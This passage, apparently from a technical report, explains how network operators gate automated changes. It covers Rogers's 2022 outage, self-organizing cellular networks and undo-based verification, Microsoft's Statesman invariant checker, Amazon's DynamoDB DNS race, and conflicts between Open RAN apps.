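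The low rating exempted the change from laboratory tests and higher-level approval. Staff deleted the filter at 4:43 a.m., and the core routers began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service. Xona considered the rating contrary to industry practice, which is to class changes to a core network's route distribution rules as high-risk and test them in a laboratory first.

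The algorithm used five successful phases as evidence about the sixth, but none of them had tested what would happen without the filter. Even if the phases had been alike, five successes would have been weak evidence, because a type of change that fails one time in four still succeeds five times in a row about 24% of the time (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). A record of success also doesn't show how large a failure could be. According to the review, the rating did not account for the danger that a routing change at the edge of the network posed to the core.

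The later safeguards were weak too. Rogers's audit of the change did not catch the error. Automatic rollback restores a router's old configuration if an engineer loses contact with it before confirming a change, but Rogers had not set it up on the routers involved. Xona could not tell whether it would have helped on the routers where staff removed the filter. Rogers had also made several changes that night, which made it hard to decide which to reverse, and it took about 14 hours to find the cause.

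Rogers has since replaced the algorithm. The new one would have rated the change "High", because it belongs to a "restricted" type that needs a stricter audit and approval from senior technical staff. Xona judged this more comprehensive but also complex, and thought Rogers would have to use it to find out how well it works.

The change itself would rank low on TM Forum's scale, since Rogers's staff planned it and deleted the filter. But Rogers had automated the choice of how much human approval the change needed, and an autonomy level for the change would not reflect that.

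### One scale or five

In August 2026 Zhang and colleagues raised a broader objection, that the degree of automation is an "unreliable proxy" for whether anyone should trust a system to change a network. In their view, TM Forum's levels give a coarse picture of one property, the authority that people have delegated. They propose to describe a system on five axes. Their examples include the controller of B4, the network that links Google's data centers, and an assistant built on a language model that drafts configuration changes:

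| Axis | Lowest grade | Highest grade | B4's controller | Drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision logic | D0: fixed reactions | D3: planning that compares alternatives | D1 | Up to D2 |
| Adaptability | A0: changes only by hand | A3: continuous self-adaptation | A1 | Not graded |
| Knowledge | K0: raw measurements | K3: outside sources and known limits of its models | K2 | Up to K3 |
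| Control delegation | C0: people approve every substantive action | C4: self-governing within a declared scope | C2 | C0–C1 |
| Interface | I0: device commands | I3: conversation and explanations | I1 | Up to I3 |

The assistant can rank higher than B4's controller on decision logic, knowledge and interface, yet it needs approval to apply any change, while B4's controller handles routine changes alone. This arrangement is sensible because B4's controller uses a model of its network to optimize explicit goals within a narrow scope, whereas the assistant can fluently explain a draft that is wrong. Zhang and colleagues also warn against reading every axis as a ranking of quality, since a simple optimizer can be easier to audit than a learned policy.

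Zhang and colleagues argue that more delegation needs support from the other axes, and that verification and rollback can limit the risk but cannot make up for missing knowledge. Rogers's algorithm, for example, had the authority to waive tests and approvals but had too little information about what the filter did. Zhang and colleagues treat assurance and security as constraints that apply across all five axes, so grades on every axis still wouldn't specify which checks a change must pass.

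The argument for a single scale is mostly practical. Bain, which works with TM Forum on the tool, describes an Asian operator where the levels gave network staff, customer service, IT and vendors a shared language for deciding what to automate. A single number per scenario also lets an operator track its progress from year to year. Five grades would require more judgments, and TM Forum is already struggling to make a single judgment objective. Zhang and colleagues call their own grades approximate and intend the axes to complement the levels, not replace them.

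Certificates would be more useful for understanding approval, though, if each one listed the checks a change must pass, the cases that go to a person, and the conditions under which the system reverses a change. Neither one number nor five can convey this. Ericsson's description of the NBN Co system already covers part of this by mentioning automatic rollback.

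## Self-organizing cellular networks

In December 2008 the mobile industry published rules on when an automated change to a radio network needs the operator's approval. The rules applied to self-organizing networks (SON), in which software sets up new base stations, tunes their settings and responds to failures. With 4G (LTE), operators were about to have more base stations from more manufacturers, and they hoped SON would hold down the cost of running them.

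### How SON became a standard

The operators acted first, through an alliance called Next Generation Mobile Networks (NGMN). In the alliance's *Next Generation Mobile Networks Beyond HSPA & EVDO* (2006), staff from seven operators, including T-Mobile, China Mobile and Vodafone, described what they wanted after 3G. Its *Informative List of SON Use Cases* (2007) collected practical examples. By the time it published *Use Cases related to Self Organising Network, Overall Description* (2008), the operators had a common understanding of the subject and expected manufacturers to deliver feasibility studies.

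3GPP began standardizing self-organizing networks in Release 8, its first set of LTE standards. According to *From 4G to 5G* (2017), Release 8 covered concepts and the automatic setup of base stations, Release 9 added self-optimization and self-healing, and releases from 10 onward added coordination between functions. The basic rules are in TS 32.500, whose current edition is ETSI's *Telecommunication management; Self-Organizing Networks (SON); Concepts and requirements* (2025). The specification leaves the algorithms to manufacturers and warns that different algorithms in neighboring equipment can cause "ping-pong effects".

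### One function of each kind

Self-configuration brings a new base station into service. It includes giving each cell, the area that one set of antennas covers, an identifier that phones can recognize. LTE has only 504 identifiers, according to *Graph Coloring Based Physical-Cell-ID Assignment*, so cells have to reuse them. Neighboring cells must not share an identifier, and no cell may have two neighbors with the same one. If cell A borders two cells numbered 17 and a phone reports a strong signal from cell 17, A can't tell which of the two should take over the connection. Correcting an identifier later interrupts service in the cell.

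Self-optimization adjusts a working network. For example, *Small Cell Deployments* (2012) describes small cells that tune their handover thresholds, which determine when a phone is transferred from one cell to another, to the traffic load.

Self-healing deals with failures. When a base station fails, its neighbors can raise their power or tilt their antennas to cover part of the gap. *Simplicial Homology for Future Cellular Networks* (2013) notes that cellular networks often lack the redundancy to withstand such failures.

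### Open loop, closed loop and stop points

TS 32.500 defines two modes. In open loop, a change that a SON function proposes takes effect only after the operator responds. In closed loop, it takes effect without a response. A function in 3GPP's open loop may well measure its results, unlike the open-loop scripts that Zhang and colleagues describe, but engineers review its proposals.

According to the specification, operators will move from open to closed loop as they come to trust a function. Engineers remove the pause for confirmation, all at once or gradually, then periodically check that the network still meets its targets. If the function produces unexpected performance, they return to manual operation. The specification doesn't define how much evidence should justify the move or mention restoring settings the function has already changed.

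A later specification, TS 28.627, loosens the open-loop mode. Under its chapter *6 Specification level requirements*, published by 3GPP, an operator can decide case by case whether an open-loop action needs confirmation, so an open-loop change may have gone ahead without it. Another chapter, available as itecspec's *5.1 Requirements*, provides for periods in which a function may not act. An operator could use these to keep settings unchanged during a major event.

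Self-configuration has its own control, the stop point, where the process pauses until the operator resumes it or terminates it for good. 3GPP TS 32.501, *Telecommunication management; Self-configuration of network elements; Concepts and requirements* (2013), lists 21 activities that take a base station from installation to readiness. The station obtains an address, downloads software and settings, connects to the core network and its neighbors, and tests itself. If the system offers stop points, the operator can select which ones to use. The specification suggests using the pause to confirm that the next step has the input data it needs.

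However, 3GPP does not prescribe the steps, their order or which of them have stop points, so one manufacturer could offer a stop just before the station starts to carry traffic while another leaves it out. The specification does require that software be able to check the syntax, meaning and consistency of radio settings that need coordination between cells. This check is a limited gate, because consistent values can still give poor service. 3GPP's *Management capabilities*, part of the newer specification TS 28.317, keeps the stop points.

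### Two functions, one threshold

Confirmation and stop points apply to one function at a time, but some problems arise only when two functions run together. The standard example is load balancing, which moves phones out of crowded cells, and handover optimization, which is meant to prevent failed handovers.

Suppose phones move from cell A to cell B once B's signal is at least 3 decibels (dB) stronger, or about twice as strong. A is crowded and B has room. A smaller margin moves phones to B sooner, which relieves A, but B's signal is weaker at that point and more handovers fail. With invented but plausible numbers:

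| Margin | Load on A | Failed handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 dB | 90% | 1% |
| 2 dB | 85% | 2% |
| 1 dB | 80% | 3% |
| −1 dB | 70% | 6% |

At −1 dB, phones move even when B's signal is slightly weaker than A's. Load balancing lowers the margin by 4 dB whenever A's load exceeds 80%. Handover optimization raises it by 4 dB whenever more than 2% of handovers fail. Both check every 15 minutes:

1. At 9:00 the margin is 3 dB and A is 90% full. Load balancing lowers the margin to −1 dB.
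2. At 9:15 A is 70% full, but 6% of handovers are failing. Handover optimization raises the margin to 3 dB.
3. At 9:30 A is 90% full again, and load balancing lowers the margin to −1 dB.

The cycle continues as long as the crowd stays. If 1,000 phones move from A to B every 15 minutes, the number of failures alternates between 10 and 60, for an average of 35. A fixed margin of 1 dB would cause 30 failures and keep A at its limit the whole time, so the two functions together do worse than a fixed setting. Smaller steps would reduce the swing but not end it. The load limit requires a margin of 1 dB or less and the failure limit requires 2 dB or more, so no setting satisfies both.

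### Coordinators

Before self-organizing networks (SON), operators dealt with competing goals by retuning their networks by hand from time to time, according to *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026). With SON, that job passed to a coordinator, a program that accepts or rejects the SON functions' requests before any setting changes.

A coordinator can rank the functions, but a ranking only settles requests made at the same time. In the example, load balancing makes its request at 9:00 and handover optimization at 9:15, so the cycle continues whichever ranks higher. The coordinator could break the cycle with a lock, refusing all other requests to change that margin for an hour after the 9:00 change. But the lock would also preserve a bad setting, with 60 failed handovers every 15 minutes.

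Running the functions at different speeds can help. Handover optimization could set a permitted range for the margin once a day, say 2 to 4 dB, and load balancing could adjust the margin within that range every 15 minutes. The margin would then settle at 2 dB, with cell A at 85% load. That is still over A's limit, which is acceptable only if the operator has decided that failed handovers matter more than a crowded cell.

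Two European research projects worked on such arrangements. SOCRATES, which began in 2008, discussed a function that would watch for undesired behavior. According to Tsvetkov, Ali-Tolppa and colleagues in *A Steiner Tree-Based Verification Approach for Handling Topology Changes in Self-Organizing Networks*, the function was meant to detect oscillating settings and odd combinations of measurements, such as many access attempts during light traffic, but SOCRATES did not develop the idea into a working concept. Its successor, SEMAFOUR, tried to reduce conflicts by deriving the self-organizing functions' settings from the operator's ranked goals.

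Strict coordination slows the network's response. *Optimistic concurrency control in self-organizing networks using automatic coordination and verification* (2016) describes a trade-off between avoiding conflicts and letting functions run quickly in parallel. In *A graph coloring approach for scheduling undo actions in self-organizing networks* (2015), Tsvetkov, Sanneck and Carle point out that a typical coordinator has rules only for known conflicts and doesn't observe what happens after it approves a change. 3GPP TS 32.500 only recommends that SON solutions prevent or minimize negative influences between functions.

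### Verification by undo

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Nokia worked on the missing observation under the name "SON verification". Unlike the network verifier described earlier, it proves nothing. It lets a change take effect, compares the network's performance with its usual performance, and reverses the change if the difference is large. Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa, in *An Adaptive Observation Window for Verifying Configuration Changes in Self-Organizing Networks*, presented in March 2016, describe the steps:

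1. Group the cells: the software takes the changed cell and the cells that the change could affect, usually its direct neighbors. This group is the verification area.
2. Detect abnormal performance: it compares current measurements with those from a period of normal operation.
3. Undo: if the area has degraded, the software requests a return to the changed cell's earlier settings.

In the second step, the software calculates how many standard deviations a measurement is from the average. In the paper's example, a cell completed between 99.1% and 99.9% of its handovers in six normal periods and now completes 90.2%, which is 2.26 standard deviations below the average.

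That score understates the drop because the average and standard deviation include the bad value. The drop is about 31 standard deviations when measured against the six normal values alone. With seven values, the method can't produce a score below about −2.27, so a cell in which every handover failed would score almost the same as this one. More training data lowers that limit, to about −8.3 with 70 normal values, and the training run for the paper's experiments lasted 70 rounds.

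Timing is another difficulty. A function that tunes an antenna may try several settings, some of which make service worse for a while, and an early undo would cut the search short. Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa therefore smooth the scores. If χ is a cell's latest score, averaged over several measurements, and τ is the smoothed score, then

new τ = αχ + (1 − α) × old τ.

The weight α is 0.2 for scores less than one standard deviation from normal, 0.4 for scores between one and two, and 0.8 beyond that. An area becomes ready for verification when the average τ of its cells falls below −1.75.

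Suppose every cell in an area starts at τ = 0. If they all drop to −2.5, τ falls to −2.0 and verification begins at once. If they drop to −1.9 and stay there, verification begins only after five rounds of measurement, which is more than eight hours at the paper's 100 minutes per round. If they stay at −1.5, τ approaches −1.5 but never reaches the threshold, so a lasting, moderate loss of quality never triggers verification. Google's engineers had similar trouble with their "slow wrecks".

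To test the method, Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa simulated 32 LTE cells with 1,500 users moving at walking pace. They gave nine cells outdated antenna settings and let SON functions correct them, in seven runs of 12 rounds each. Two earlier verification methods reacted to temporary drops in performance and reversed changes that the functions needed, and the two busiest areas never returned to normal. With smoothed scores, the verifier stopped intervening in those areas after the fourth round, and they performed better than under either earlier method. But the test favored verifiers that intervened less, because the functions were repairing a bad configuration and none of them did lasting harm.

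*A Scoring Method for the Verification of Configuration Changes in Self-Organizing Networks* (2015) uses a different method, in which changes gain or lose points according to how the cells perform. Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa object that a change with a long record of good scores needs many bad ones before the software considers undoing it. Rogers's risk algorithm had much the same weakness.

### When undo requests collide

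Often several cells change at about the same time. In an example from Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa, cells 1, 3 and 5 have new settings, and cells 2 and 4 have degraded:

| Changed cell | Verification area | Degraded cells in the area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 4 |

Any of the three changes could be the cause. Undoing all three at once might restore service quickly, but could discard two useful changes. If the software undoes them one at a time, starting with the most likely cause, it has to wait for new measurements after each step.

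The graph coloring method schedules the undo requests by representing each one as a point, drawing a line between any two that collide, and coloring the points so that no line joins two of the same color. Requests with the same color can run at the same time. Here all three requests collide with one another, so they need three colors and three time slots. If the operator has only two slots available, the method in *A Constraint Optimization-Based Resolution of Verification Collisions in Self-Organizing Networks* (2015) selects which requests to merge. *A minimum spanning tree-based approach for reducing verification collisions in self-organizing networks* instead shrinks the verification areas to remove false collisions.

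An undo plan for one real LTE network from 28 November 2013 had 166 undo actions in its first time slot and two in its second. A plan from 4 December had 52, all in the first slot. Tsvetkov and colleagues warn that so many pending undo actions raise the chance of reversing good changes. They do not report how many of the 166 changes had done harm, or whether the operator carried out the plan.

A cell's measurements can become abnormal for reasons other than a change of settings. Tsvetkov and colleagues show that traffic in an LTE cell near a stadium departed from its usual pattern mainly because of events there. Undoing a change of settings cannot correct this. Similarly, when a small cell switches off to save energy at a quiet hour, its neighbors' measurements shift, and the software may reverse an unrelated antenna adjustment in one of them.

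Their remedy handles such on-demand cells separately. It models the network as a graph, treating links between heavily loaded cells as longer, and searches for a short tree that connects all the permanent cells. On-demand cells that help shorten the tree may switch on, and the rest switch off. In a simulation of part of Helsinki, with 32 large cells and nine small ones, a SON function adjusted the antennas of 16 large cells while groups of 75 to 150 users came and went. Ordinary verification reversed some harmless antenna changes. The new method brought all 16 cells closer to their normal load. Tsvetkov's dissertation, *Verification of Autonomic Actions in Mobile Communication Networks* (2017), includes both corrections, restoring settings and switching cells on or off.

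These systems undo changes without consulting the SON functions. For 5G, Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa proposed consulting the functions first and letting a function reject the undo if it needs more steps to reach its goal. This would prevent some false alarms, but it would also let a faulty function delay its own correction.

### Proof before, statistics after

Some SON decisions can be proved correct before deployment. *Towards Automated Verification of Autonomous Networks* applies model checking, which searches every state a model can reach, to algorithms that assign cell identifiers. This finds potential conflicts at the design stage. It is feasible because the list of neighbors and their identifiers is enough to determine whether two of them conflict.

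The effect of a new handover margin also depends on where people walk, what they are doing on their phones and how buildings reflect the signal. A proof would need a model of all this, whereas SON verification needs only a record of normal performance and can catch harmful interactions that nobody thought to model. However, users experience a fault before verification can detect it. In Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa's simulation, verification could begin only after the third round, five hours into a run. In a live network, some effects become measurable only when enough people are using it, such as during weekday peak hours. The two approaches can be combined by using proofs to check identifiers and logical limits, and undoing other changes if they cause harm. Researchers have since also put a logical check in front of learned antenna control.

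There is much less evidence from live SON deployments than from simulations. Wadud and colleagues reviewed 106 papers on conflicts between control functions, published from 2012 to November 2026, and found that simulation dominates the work on SON and that there are significant gaps in checking the network after a conflict has been resolved. The second problem now extends to Open RAN's xApps. 3GPP's basic SON rules do not require operators to disclose which functions they run in closed loop and which still wait for an engineer. Without such records, it is hard to tell how often operators trusted a function enough to remove that wait, or how often they had to restore it.

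## Microsoft's Statesman and invariant checks on concurrent applications

SON verification undoes a harmful combination of changes after phones have lost service. Inside a data center, software can reject such a combination beforehand, because a rack's connection depends on switches and cables, which are much easier to model than radio conditions. Microsoft built Statesman to do this. *A Network-State Management Service* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2014) describes its first months in ten data centers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

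### Sound decisions that clash

Several automated applications, each from a different team, worked on those networks at the same time. One upgraded switch software, and another shut down links that corrupted packets. A third, still in a pilot, did traffic engineering, choosing the paths for traffic between data centers. Each application ran its own closed loop, and they could clash much as xApps can in a radio network.

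A group of racks might reach the rest of the data center through two switches, A and B. The repair application detects that A is corrupting packets and shuts it down, since B is up. At the same time, the upgrade application takes B out of service, since A is up. Either change would have been safe on its own, but together they disconnect the racks.

Microsoft's applications run without coordinating directly with one another, and they can change the network only through Statesman. Sun and colleagues decided against merging them into one program because they expected it to become too complex to extend. They also decided against making each application account for the others' plans, because engineers would then have to retest all of them whenever one changed.

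### How a proposal reaches a switch

Statesman describes the network as a list of variables, such as the firmware version of a particular switch, and keeps three versions of the list. The observed state records what the monitors last measured. A proposed state contains the values one application wants to change. The target state collects all the changes Statesman has accepted. Sun and colleagues took the idea from version control, in which programmers copy shared code, edit their copies and submit the edits for merging.

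The variables depend on one another. A switch needs power before it can run firmware, firmware before anyone can configure it, and a working configuration before software can control its routes. Statesman uses a model of these dependencies to work out whether each variable can currently change. The traffic-engineering application can therefore find out that a path is unavailable without having to track the firmware upgrade that blocks it.

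A program called the checker works through the proposals in rounds:

1. It reads the observed and target states. If a failure has made an accepted change impossible for now, the checker marks that change to be skipped.
2. It takes the next proposal and removes the parts that the network can't carry out, such as a new address for a link that is down for maintenance.
3. It compares the rest with the target state. If the proposal clashes with another application's accepted change, the newer one wins, unless the operator has chosen to use locks on that device.
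4. It applies the combined changes to a graph of the network and tests the invariants on the result.
5. If the invariants hold, it adds the proposal to the target state. Otherwise it rejects the proposal with a reason, and the application can submit a different one.

Step 2 can accept part of a proposal and reject the rest. Sun and colleagues had seen no harm from this, but they planned to let applications group variables that must change together.

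Microsoft used locks on the border routers that connect its data centers. Before upgrading a router, the upgrade application takes a high-priority lock on it. The traffic-engineering application then can't get its own low-priority lock, so it moves its traffic to other routers, and the upgrade starts once the load has dropped to zero. Previously, engineers had to arrange a maintenance window for the upgrade and watch it closely.

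The last component, the updater, compares the target state with the observed state and sends commands to remove any difference. It keeps no record of earlier attempts. If a command fails, the difference remains, and the updater tries again in the next round. During an upgrade of about 250 switches, one switch's memory was full, and it needed four hours of retries. Others became unstable on the new firmware, and Statesman kept retrying until they stabilized, whereas a more cautious system might have rolled them back.

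Engineers also took one upgraded switch out of service and reset it by hand to its factory firmware. When the switch returned, Statesman detected the difference and upgraded it again. This was harmless, but engineers with a good reason to keep the old firmware would have had to change the target state first.

The checks added little delay. Statesman managed 1.5 million variables, with up to 394,000 in one data center. A round of checking took 0.5 to 7.6 seconds in most data centers, and in the most complex one, 99% of rounds finished within 11.2 seconds. Sun and colleagues also made a link drop packets and timed the repair application's response. Checking took 0.28% of the total time, while sending the shutdown command to the switch and waiting for it to take effect took 57.7%.

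### Two invariants and a rack with four paths

No person approves individual proposals in Statesman. Engineers exercise control by choosing the invariants, and Microsoft used two:

- Connectivity: every pair of racks in a data center must have a physical path between them, and every rack must have one to the border routers.
- Capacity: at least 99% of the pairs of racks must keep at least 50% of the capacity they have when all links work.

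Capacity here means the most traffic the links could carry between two racks, regardless of how much they are carrying. The 99% threshold also leaves some slack. In a data center with n racks, each rack is in 2/n of the pairs. With 1,000 racks that is 0.2%, so five racks could fall far below half their capacity without violating the second invariant, although the first would still protect their last path. Some slack is deliberate because, as Sun and colleagues point out, an invariant requiring every switch to be up would get in the way of upgrades.

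The check is easiest to follow for a single rack with four equal paths to the rest of the network and a simpler rule, that this rack must keep half its capacity. The upgrade application wants to take down paths 1 and 2, and the repair application wants to take down path 3:

| Change | Paths left | Capacity left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade alone | 2 of 4 | 50% | Allowed |
| Repair alone | 3 of 4 | 75% | Allowed |
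| Both | 1 of 4 | 25% | Checker refuses whichever comes second |

If the upgrade comes first, the checker tests the repair against a target state that already lacks paths 1 and 2, and rejects it. The faulty path then keeps corrupting packets until the upgrade ends, unless the operator has given repairs priority. If the repair comes first, the upgrade application can still upgrade one path at a time. If the faulty path is path 1, both changes can proceed, because together they remove only two paths.

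In one of Microsoft's data centers, the upgrade application was working through ten groups of racks, with four switches per group, and normally upgraded two switches at once. In the fourth group, the repair application shut down a faulty link between one rack and switch 1, which left that rack with 75% of its capacity. The checker allowed switches 1 and 2 to be upgraded together because the rack had already lost its link to switch 1. It then allowed switches 3 and 4 to be upgraded only one at a time. The upgrade returned to its usual pace in the fifth group.

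### Prices and votes

Unlike Statesman, two other designs from the same period compare the value of competing proposals. Both are for software-defined networks (SDN), in which a central program controls the switches.

In the first, *Corybantic* (AuYoung, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013), some applications propose small changes in each round, and every application values every proposal, for example in dollars. A coordinator picks the proposal with the highest total value, and the affected applications carry it out. Wang reproduces this procedure in the lecture slides *Corybantic and Athens*.

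In an invented example, turning off a spare switch would save $4 an hour in electricity and lose $3 an hour in customer revenue. A reliability application estimates a 1 in 20,000 chance per hour of an outage that would cost $10,000, an expected loss of $0.50 an hour. The net gain is $0.50 an hour, so the switch is turned off. If the estimated chance were 1 in 5,000, the expected loss would be $2 an hour and the switch would stay on. An invariant requiring the spare switch would keep it on in both cases.

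An application's preferences are often hard to express in dollars. *Democratic Resolution of Resource Conflicts Between SDN Control Programs* (AuYoung, Ma and colleagues, 2014) therefore replaces prices with voting in a system called Athens. Applications don't have to reveal their objectives. The suitable voting method depends on how precisely applications can compare proposals and whether their scores use comparable scales.

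In an example from the paper, a customer wants five virtual machines with 100 megabits per second (Mb/s) each, and the data center has four racks. A fault-tolerance application spreads the machines across all four, so the failure of one rack disables at most two of them. But the link to the rack with two machines then needs 200 Mb/s for this customer. A bandwidth application would put all five in one rack. This needs no capacity on the links between racks, but the customer loses every machine if that rack fails. There is no obvious way to weigh a lost machine against a megabit of bandwidth. Voting avoids that comparison, but if each application names only its favorite, a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. AuYoung and colleagues found that their methods produced better allocations than fixed priorities or letting applications take turns.

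A proposal can have a high total or a majority and still be unsafe. Athens lets an application state hard limits, such as the size of a switch's forwarding table, but someone has to write an application that covers each limit. Sun and colleagues argue that operators need a separate system to enforce invariants in any case. Wang objects in a slide deck that Statesman ignores network performance when it resolves conflicts. An operator could combine the approaches by holding the vote only among proposals that pass the checker.

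### How a check went stale at Amazon

Statesman's checker catches the 25% case because it tests the second change against a record that includes the first. Two checkers working simultaneously from the same old record would have approved both changes. An outage at Amazon in October 2025 began when software acted on a correct check that had since gone out of date.

The outage began in DynamoDB, a database service on which many of Amazon's other cloud services rely. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's system for translating names into addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, from Amazon's cloud division, describes two kinds of program that keep these records up to date. The Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists where DynamoDB's traffic should go. Three copies of the Enactor, in separate locations so that one can fail safely, each pick up the latest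 plan and write it to DNS. With made-up plan numbers, the failure in the Northern Virginia region went like this:

1. Enactor 1 picks up plan 110 and confirms that it is newer than the plan in force.
2. Enactor 1 runs into long delays. Meanwhile the Planner writes many newer plans.
3. Enactor 2 finishes applying plan 145 and begins to delete plans that are much older.
4. Enactor 1, still relying on its check from step 1, writes plan 110 over plan 145.
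5. Enactor 2's clean-up deletes plan 110 because of its age. That plan is now in force, so DynamoDB's name no longer leads to any address.

New connections to DynamoDB in the region failed from 11:48 p.m. until engineers restored the records at 2:25 a.m., and the effects on other services lasted into the next afternoon.

Craig Howard, an engineer on Amazon's DynamoDB team, said in a talk that an Enactor had to hold a lock to change a DNS record, and that the locks worked (*AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript published by Kazuya). Enactor 1 fell behind because it failed to get the lock several times in a row, and it held the lock properly when it wrote the old plan. The lock prevented two Enactors from writing at once, but it didn't make Enactor 1 repeat its check.

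A rollback feature then blocked the repair, because every update had to point a "rollback record" at the plan previously in force. That plan had been deleted, so this step failed and no Enactor could install a new one. Many of the engineers' repair tools also depended on the Enactors. Amazon switched off the automation worldwide and had it running again everywhere, with a fix, by October 28.

Younas (2025) reproduced the race with a model checker, and Murat Demirbas's *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) builds on that work. The race could not occur when the model treated an Enactor's work as a single indivisible step, but after Demirbas split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, the model checker found a sequence that deletes the active plan. Demirbas says the split trades safety for speed, since one long step would hold up other work while its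 slow parts finished.

Howard's team built its own formal model after the outage and found that the original design had been correct. The code had drifted from that design over the years, so proving the design correct would not necessarily have prevented the outage.

Checking and applying a plan in one step prevents stale checks. The command that installs a plan should include a condition, such as "install plan 110 only if the plan in force is older". In step 4 above, the plan in force is 145, so the command would fail. Amazon's lock already used this kind of condition. Each update began by deleting the lock record in its expected form, and the whole update failed if the record had changed, but there was no similar condition on the plan number.

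Statesman meets this requirement for competing proposals, because a single checker handles each data center and tests each proposal against everything it has accepted so far. It meets the requirement less well for the physical network, because a switch may fail after the check but before the updater acts. The checker retests the target state in every round, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. No lock can keep a switch from failing, so an operator also needs some margin. In the four-path example, the rule could require the rack to keep half its capacity even after one more failure. The checker would then allow only one path to be down at a time.

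### What the checker takes for granted

A well-timed check can still miss a danger that no invariant covers. Microsoft's two invariants cover links and switches and leave out routes by design. When Rogers deleted its filter in 2022, every link stayed in place, so the change would have passed both. Sun and colleagues note that operators could add an invariant against routing loops and dead ends. That invariant still wouldn't cover a core that fails under too many routes.

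The checker also needs a correct and current view of the network. Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *CrossCheck*, studied the reports on all major outages in a large cloud operator's long-distance network from 2019 to 2024. In more than a third of those outages, the control software had worked from inputs that didn't match the state of the network. In one case, a faulty update made programs report on their regions before all the routers had answered, so the resulting map was missing roughly a third of the available capacity. The controller chose the best paths for that map, which caused congestion. The checks on its inputs didn't catch the problem because they looked for obvious errors, such as a region with no capacity.

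CrossCheck compares such inputs with traffic counters on the routers. If both ends of a link count 10 Gb/s but the controller's demand figures account for only 7 Gb/s, the demand figures are probably wrong. If one end counts 0 while the other end and the neighboring links agree on 10 Gb/s, the counter reading 0 is probably faulty. CrossCheck ran alongside the live network for four weeks, without being able to block anything. It detected the one bad input known to have occurred and raised no false alarms. A single incident is little evidence, but in simulations CrossCheck also detected every error of 5% or more in the demand figures.

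Finally, a gate protects only against changes that pass through it. Google's CAPA avoids this problem because it is the only route to the devices' management controls. People could bypass Statesman, as the hand-reset switch showed, and it could only react to what they had done.

### Re-checking the work of AI agents

In several designs from 2026, AI agents propose changes, as Statesman's applications do, and a conventional program decides on them. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) presents EvidenceNet, which determines whether a change that several agents made together has worked. Each successful configuration command advances a counter, and EvidenceNet then treats all earlier measurements as out of date. It runs its check again immediately before declaring the task complete.

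EvidenceNet rejected outdated measurements in all nine tests, whereas a version that checked only their content accepted them every time. It also uses a language model to assess the evidence, but two models accepted all 24 files in which the researchers had planted a defect. A simple program written for those defects rejected all 24. The prototype can't detect changes that bypass it. It also judges the outcome after the network has changed, so it can block the next step but can't prevent the first fault.

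A counter for the whole network would be hard to use at scale. In *A Reliable Network Management Workflow System at Scale*, a project with engineers from Meta, Xia, Hsu and colleagues describe thousands of configuration changes a day in a global network. At 5,000 a day, a change occurs every 17 seconds on average, so under a network-wide counter, evidence that takes a minute to collect would usually be out of date before it was complete. Re-checks therefore have to be limited to what a change could affect. For example, if the live network has changed since a proposed change passed its checks, *Aether* (2026) retests only the affected layers of its network model. *Mnemosyne* (2026) requires a new check only when two proposals overlap in scope.

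*When AI Agents Commit* (2026) notes that the evidence behind a decision, the policy in force and the agent's permission to act can go stale, just as data about the network can. In its tests, ordinary database transactions let errors through in five of seven scenarios, including one in which an agent had lost its permission before its change took effect.

Limiting the scope of a check can let conflicting changes through. *OpenKedge* (2026) checks agents' proposals for conflicts before anything runs, and lets two proposals go ahead together if they affect separate resources. In the four-path example, the upgrade affects paths 1 and 2, and the repair affects path 3. If each path counted as a separate resource, both changes would pass and leave the rack with 25% of its capacity. To prevent this, engineers would have to define the rack's total capacity as a resource that both changes use.

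## Conflicting control loops in Open RAN and zero-touch management

Engineers need to know what each change affects to list the resources that two changes share. Knowing this is harder in a radio network than in a data center. In some newer mobile networks, the programs that change radio settings also come from different companies, which may know nothing about each other's products.

### Apps on two controllers

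In a traditional radio access network, a single manufacturer usually supplies both the hardware and the software. Open RAN standardizes the interfaces between the parts so that an operator can mix suppliers. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group of operators, manufacturers and researchers, writes the specifications. They include two controllers that host apps from independent developers:

- The near-real-time controller runs xApps, whose control loops take between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. An xApp might move a phone from one cell to another.
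- The non-real-time controller runs rApps, whose loops take longer than 1 second. An rApp might switch off a cell at a quiet hour, or set policies for the xApps.

Self-organizing network functions act locally, on what one base station can observe. Adamczyk and Kliks (2023), in *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC*, point out that Open RAN controllers observe the whole managed network and optimize it centrally. This makes a gate easier to build, because all xApp commands go through one place. But the apps can conflict with one another, and an xApp can contradict an rApp's policy.

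The number of possible conflicts grows quickly. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) count more than 2,000 adjustable parameters per cell in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*. They estimate that 20 xApps sharing just five parameters produce about 10,000 combinations to check in every control interval.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three types of conflict between xApps. Adamczyk and Kliks illustrate each with a pair of apps:

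- Direct: two apps give contradictory commands for the same parameter. One xApp assigns a phone to cell A, and right afterwards another assigns it to cell B. Only the later command has an effect, and the first xApp may draw the wrong conclusions about what its own command did.
- Indirect: two apps change different parameters that influence the same part of the network's operation. One xApp tilts an antenna, while another changes a cell's offset, a number that makes the cell more or less attractive to phones. Both move the boundary at which phones change cells, and it can swing widely as each app reacts to the other.
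- Implicit: the apps interfere in a way that is hard to observe or trace. One xApp maximizes service quality for a group of users while another minimizes the number of handovers, and each disturbs the other's results through settings that have no obvious connection.

The load-balancing and handover functions that fought over one threshold in the earlier example were in direct conflict.

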